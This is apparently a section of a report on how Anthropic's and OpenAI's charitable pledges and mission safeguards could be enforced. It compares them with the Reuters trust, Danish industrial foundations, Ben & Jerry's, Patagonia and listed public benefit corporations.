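All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock in the company. The prospectus mentions only their "personal equity in Anthropic", so the pledge would not cover money a founder made elsewhere, though news reports often describe it as 80% of their wealth. Dario Amodei announced the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

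*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the share price from the last private funding round. At the listing price a few weeks later, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion.

Each founder controls their own gift and may give to working charities, private foundations they run themselves, or donor-advised funds. They have not said who will receive the money or when. They could not give most of it yet, because an agreement made for the listing prevents them from selling most of their shares for up to a year.

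A founder who changes their mind faces no legal consequences. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, particularly if the charity has spent money because it expected the gift, but the founders have not named a charity that could bring such a case. The wording also protects Anthropic, because investors would struggle to argue that it misled them about a gift it described as revocable.

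Anthropic told the Associated Press that about 20% of its shares would go to the "public good" (*Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026). The largest part of that total is the founders' pledges, which make up about 8% of the company and are the easiest part for their owners to take back.

The founders have a strong reason to keep their word, since they have repeated it in public and breaking it would badly damage their reputations. But reputation is weaker protection over decades. Ortutay recalls that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 share prospectus, though the motto did not bind the company, and that critics have since accused Google of abandoning it.

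### Who could enforce each promise

The table ranks the current promises from the easiest to enforce to the hardest.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Deadline | If the giver defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| More OpenAI shares for the Foundation if the price rises over tenfold | The Foundation, under its agreement with the company | After 15 years | The Foundation can sue for the shares |
| Using the Foundation's present assets for charity | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | None | A court can step in if directors misuse them |
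| Anthropic's match of employees' gifts | Probably the employees, under the plan's terms | Depends on the plan | They could claim the missing shares |
| The Foundation's $25 billion programme | Nobody, as to amount or speed | None | The money stays in the charity |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's board; in theory, its stockholders | None | The shares stay with the company |
| The founders' 80% | Nobody | None | The founder keeps the shares |

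The Foundation's $25 billion programme is safer than its place in the table might suggest. If the Foundation spends too little, the public benefit is delayed but the wealth still belongs to a charity, whereas Anthropic's founders would keep any money they failed to give.

OpenAI's old profit cap would have ranked among the most binding promises because it was part of a contract. But the company, its investors and the nonprofit agreed to replace it. An enforceable promise protects the public only if the party that can enforce it refuses to give it up for too little in return, or the attorney general who supervises that party blocks the deal.

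### Does owning shares give a charity a reason to want growth?

A charity whose wealth is in one company's shares gains when that company grows, even if the growth is bad for the public. This conflict of interest is most serious at the OpenAI Foundation, because its board also has to restrain the company. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, ten times what it planned in March to spend over a year. Its directors could sincerely believe that releasing the model would save more lives, through medical research, than delaying it.

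Taylor answers that a more successful OpenAI gives the Foundation more to spend on its mission. Anthropic makes the same case for its fund, and both arguments are close to the idea of shared value. The argument is convincing for ordinary growth. If OpenAI sells more office software and the Foundation spends its part of the gain on vaccines, the public is better off. The argument is much less convincing when the growth comes from taking a serious risk, because grants might not repair any resulting damage.

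Keeping OpenAI's profit caps would not have solved this problem either, because they gave the nonprofit an even stronger financial interest in extreme growth. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received most of its money only if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling some of its stock and investing the money elsewhere. It would keep its right to appoint directors, and it would lose less if OpenAI failed. But it would gain less if OpenAI did very well, and selling a large stake quickly could push down the price.

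Anthropic has separated the two roles more clearly. The trustees who elect most of its directors may not own its stock, and they do not run its charitable fund. But the directors have a charitable reason to care about the share price. If the shares were just below $124.50 and the directors were considering delaying a model, they would know that the delay could also postpone a $45 billion addition to the fund.

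Recipients can also gain a financial interest in the companies' growth. According to Pollard, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. A charity that hopes for some of that money may hesitate to criticise the companies, and it will receive larger grants if their share prices rise.

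## What does the record of mission-bound organisations outside AI show?

Anthropic's trust dates from 2023 and OpenAI's present structure from 2025, so both are too new to show how such arrangements work over the long term. Some news, pharmaceutical and ice cream companies have operated under similar arrangements for decades.

### The special share at Reuters

The older arrangement most similar to Anthropic's trust is at the news agency Reuters. In 1941, amid wartime threats of censorship and propaganda, the British press bodies that owned Reuters agreed on a set of principles to keep it independent and unbiased. The current version, in Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*, begins with the rule that Reuters must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group, or faction".

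Reuters listed its shares in 1984, so anyone could try to buy control. Its owners therefore created the Reuters Founders Share Company and gave it a single share with special powers. The new company's directors, known as trustees, had to use the share to uphold the principles. They could limit any shareholder to 15% of Reuters and veto certain changes to its constitution, according to a pamphlet from the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018). A shareholder who went over the limit would lose the votes on that holding until Reuters' board had sold the excess.

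The trustees used this power early on, when the newspaper owner Rupert Murdoch, who sat on Reuters' board, built up a stake of more than 15%. They suggested that he sell and warned that they would sell the shares for him if he refused, and he sold. This account comes from *Principles and power*, an interview with Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a later chairman of the trustees, on The Baron, a website edited by a former Reuters journalist. Ellemann-Jensen became a trustee only in 2001 and heard the story from his predecessor.

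The Reuters trustees have never had the power to elect directors, which is the main power of Anthropic's trust. The company must let them discuss the appointment or removal of the editor-in-chief, but they do not decide. Ellemann-Jensen said in The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014) that they lacked the powers to get "strong and tough" with management. Their formal duty is to ensure that the company follows the principles "to the extent possible". He called this "a cover my arse clause", though he also thought it realistic, because the trustees could not watch over 60,000 employees. The share was designed to stop a buyer and gives much less protection against the company's own managers.

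### Why the trustees let Thomson in

In 2007 the Canadian information group Thomson offered $17.2 billion for Reuters. The Thomson family's investment company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined business, more than three times the limit. The trustees could have refused, but NewsWatch's *Reuters agrees to $17.2 billion buyout offer from Thomson* (2007) reported that they exempted Woodbridge for as long as the Thomson family controls it. Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007) quoted unions that accused Reuters of "riding a coach and horses through the trust's principles".

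Ellemann-Jensen defended the decision by citing a different principle, which requires Reuters to spend enough to keep its leading position in the news business. He thought it no longer had the money to do so. At his first meeting as a trustee he had admired the French Impressionist paintings on the board's floor. The paintings were gone by his second meeting, and the building was gone by his third. He told The Baron that the trustees could have said no, but then Reuters "would continue down the drain". Pehr Gyllenhammar, the chairman at the time, said that "The future of Reuters takes precedence over the principles", according to a Financial Times report cited in The Baron's *The Trust Principles*.

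In return, Woodbridge agreed to use its votes to support the principles, which now cover the whole of Thomson Reuters. If Woodbridge's stake falls to 35% or below, the trustees regain their old rights. When Thomson Reuters sold most of its financial data business in 2018, the trustees supported the deal and gained a right to block any sale of the news business. The buyers also committed the data business to a 30-year contract for Reuters news, which gives the agency a steady income. The trustees are still active, and Thomson Reuters (2026) announced their new chairman in January. These protections are real, but one family controls Reuters, which the first principle forbids.

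A young journalist in Beijing asked Ellemann-Jensen how staff could be sure that trustees who had broken the principle once would not do so again. He called it "a damned good question". The trustees had chosen to break it because they believed that Reuters could not carry out its mission without Thomson's money. Anthropic's trustees could reason the same way. If they believe that safety research depends on staying among the leading developers, they may accept a good deal of risk to keep the company there.

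Outside bodies help choose Reuters's trustees, a safeguard that Anthropic lacks. A committee nominates the 14 to 18 trustees, and the committee includes representatives of press associations and two people whom the chairman appoints after consulting the European Court of Human Rights. Thomson Reuters has two representatives on the committee, so the company has a say in the nominations but does not control them.

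### Companies that belong to foundations

Some founders have gone further and given their companies to a foundation. This is most common in northern Europe, particularly Denmark. Such a foundation has no owners or members, and according to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023), the founder cannot take the gift back. The company operates as a normal business, while the foundation spends the dividends as its charter directs. The Zeiss Foundation, which owns the German optics group Zeiss, uses the money to provide the group with capital, share surpluses with employees, and support research and community projects. A foundation also owns the engineering company Bosch.

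A foundation can keep control without owning most of the shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about three-quarters of the votes. It used them in 2025, when the company was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs. After a disagreement with the foundation over how far to renew the board, the chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chairman took over. This shows that a foundation can act forcefully against a board, although the dispute was about business performance, not a public mission.

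*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether foundation ownership makes companies more stable. It compared 394 foundation-controlled Danish companies with about 50,000 others, using accounts from 2003 to 2012.

| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Share of assets financed by owners' money, not debt | 52% | 42% |
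| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Companies alive at age 30 that were gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |

The foundation-owned companies were much larger, so Thomsen and colleagues also compared them with large companies alone, and separately with family firms. The foundation-owned companies still had less debt and more stable ownership. But their advantage over family firms was smaller, and they were not significantly less likely than family firms to close or merge in a given year.

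The study also addresses the concern that directors whom investors cannot remove will protect bad managers. Managers generally left foundation-owned companies less often than other companies, but after a loss, departures rose more sharply at foundation-owned companies than at family firms. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that owners who run a company find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives.

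### Does the foundation cause the success?

The survival figures exaggerate the effect of foundation ownership, because founders choose which companies to give away. Founders typically transfer a company about 30 years after starting it, so companies that fail earlier never enter the foundation group. The last row of the table therefore starts at age 30. Even that comparison is not entirely fair, because founders are more likely to set up a foundation for a company with good prospects than for one in decline.

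The survival figures also partly reflect the legal form itself. The study counted a company as gone if it merged into another, and many foundations have charters that require them to keep the company. The figures are therefore good evidence that the legal lock holds, but weaker evidence that it makes a business healthier.

In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) compared 97 listed companies in which a foundation was the largest owner and held at least 20% of the votes with companies of similar size in the same industries. The full sample of 296 companies covered 2001 to 2020. After adjusting for debt, growth, age and other differences, they found that the foundation-owned companies' annual return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. Investors also valued these companies more highly, by about $50 for every $100 of assets.

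Schröder and Thomsen tried to rule out selection in several ways. The foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and they argue that no founder could predict profits that far ahead. During the global financial crisis, which hit every company while ownership stayed the same, foundation-owned companies kept more of their value. Companies whose foundations had been in control for more than 45 years also did better than those whose foundations had taken control more recently. If an initial advantage were wearing off, one would expect the opposite. However, the sample excludes foundations that ruined their companies decades ago, which weakens this last test.

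Companies that choose foundation ownership do not seem to perform worse as a result, although the research does not prove that it improves performance. The finding is still useful because some economists expected owners with no personal stake in profits to run companies badly.

Nine of these foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped to fund the Danish research. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed this funding, which the original article had left out. Several of the foundations also supported the later study. The funding does not make the results wrong, but researchers without ties to the foundations should repeat the work.

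Two findings are especially relevant to AI companies. Listed foundation-owned companies earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than comparable unlisted ones, and invested less. Schröder and Thomsen think pressure from outside shareholders may be the reason, and Anthropic has just exposed itself to that pressure. More encouragingly, foundation ownership was more strongly associated with good performance in medical industries, where customers cannot easily judge what they are buying and may find it easier to trust an owner with little to gain from cutting corners. Customers are no better at judging whether an AI model is safe, but drug companies also have to satisfy regulators before they sell anything.

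Profit and survival do not show whether a company served the public. The nearest evidence is another study by the same two researchers, summarised in Copenhagen Business School's *Research*. It found that listed foundation-owned companies had higher environmental and social ratings than comparable companies between 2003 and 2020. These ratings measure general conduct, not whether a foundation would stop a profitable product because it was dangerous.

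### Ben & Jerry's after Unilever

Ben & Jerry's protected its mission through a contract that provided for independent directors while Unilever owned the company. In 2022 those directors lost a dispute with Unilever over sales in Israel, and relations did not recover. In 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever, accusing it of trying to silence the brand's activism and dismantle its board (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*).

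Unilever then separated its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum, which became Ben & Jerry's owner in December 2025. That month Magnum introduced governance rules, including a nine-year limit on directors' terms, that made the independent chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to stay. The independent directors were supposed to choose their own successors, but that right gives them much less control if the owner can decide who is eligible.

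The dispute widened in 2026. In June, co-founder Ben Cohen said Magnum was "destroying" the brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*). Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice". In July, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company funds, said it had lost its funding and might not be able to continue. Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

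On 21 August a federal judge dismissed most of the lawsuit, but claims about payments and governance survived, and the case continues with Magnum as the defendant (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). Ten days later Mirza (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* that three new independent directors had joined, with experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech. In September Magnum accused Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). Magnum had an interest in discrediting her because former independent directors were suing it at the time.

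Fried and Reiter see Ben & Jerry's as a warning about guardians who overreach, while Cohen blames the owner. "This is about the heart and soul of Ben & Jerry's," he told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. Both could be right, but the structure favoured the owner in any long dispute because Unilever and then Magnum held the shares and controlled the money, while the directors could only argue about what a contract from 2000 meant. DeepMind's founders were in the same position at Google, whereas the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust hold voting shares.

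### Patagonia's voting trust

Thomsen and colleagues note that American law imposes heavy fines on foundations that control 20% or more of a business, which helps to explain why foundation ownership is rare in the United States.

In 2022, Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave all the voting shares, 2% of the company, to a new Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the other 98%, which carries no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that works on environmental problems. Patagonia pays the Collective the profits it does not reinvest, which the company expected to be about $100 million in a normal year.

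Patagonia's purpose trust resembles Anthropic's, which also holds voting stock with no claim on profits. But Patagonia's trust holds every vote, so, unlike Anthropic's, it can choose the whole board and no outside investors can end it. The Chouinards could set such strict terms because they owned the entire company and did not need to raise money. Family members have helped to oversee the trust from the start, so it will face a harder test once they are gone.

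### Public benefit corporations on the stock market

There is much less research on public benefit corporations (PBCs) than on foundations. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), the law professors Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that ordinary venture capital firms were willing to invest in PBCs, mostly at an early stage. AI companies' experience has been similar.

The evidence on reporting is less favourable. Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) found that fewer than one in ten of the early benefit corporations it checked had published the reports that their states' laws required. Many were probably small companies without a lawyer to remind them, so the figure is weak evidence about a company like Anthropic. It does suggest that a duty to report achieves little when nobody enforces it. Neither study tested whether PBCs treat the public better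 than other companies do.

Few PBCs are publicly traded, and Ortutay notes that all of those are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. Warby Parker sells glasses and donates a pair for each one it sells. The insurer Lemonade gives part of its leftover premiums to charities its customers pick. Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, after about 99% of the votes cast by stockholders supported the change.

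Veeva's vote shows that investors in a listed company will accept the public benefit corporation form, but they were not being asked to give up much. Veeva's stated benefits are making its customers' industries more productive and creating good jobs, which a software company would want to do anyway. Warby Parker and Lemonade have missions that cost money, but they can estimate the cost in advance and include it in their prices. An AI company that may have to hold back its best model cannot budget for the loss in the same way, because it does not know when or for how long it will have to do so.

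### Why AI developers are a harder case

The missions that lasted had protectors who could not profit from selling the company. A foundation's directors do not receive its dividends, and the Reuters trustees do not gain from a higher bid. It also helped if outsiders could easily tell whether someone had broken a rule. Anyone can see whether a shareholder owns more than 15% of Reuters, or whether a foundation still controls its company. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had to defend a "social mission", and two sides can argue for years about what that means, just as they can about "responsible" development of AI.

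The successful companies could also finance themselves. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own profits, and doubt that it would work for every business. Reuters gave up its ownership limit when it ran short of money. Leading AI developers are in a worse position because they have made enormous commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic and Novo Nordisk have both shown that a company can sell shares to the public without giving up control, but a company with large fixed bills still has to earn the money to pay them.

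AI also moves faster than these arrangements had to. The Reuters trustees need to meet only twice a year, which is usually enough to deal with a takeover bid that takes months to complete. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident went from first warning to public disclosure in less than four weeks, so trustees who meet every six months could have missed it.

The most important difference is who suffers if the protection fails. When the Reuters trustees accepted Thomson, they could bargain for new safeguards and keep watching how the family behaved. If Magnum silences Ben & Jerry's, customers can buy other ice cream and the Ben & Jerry's founders can campaign under another name. A dangerous AI model could harm people who had never dealt with its maker, and a later change of directors might not undo the damage. Foundations have a good record of keeping companies alive and independent for decades, but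 none of the studies measured how often foundations prevented a disaster.
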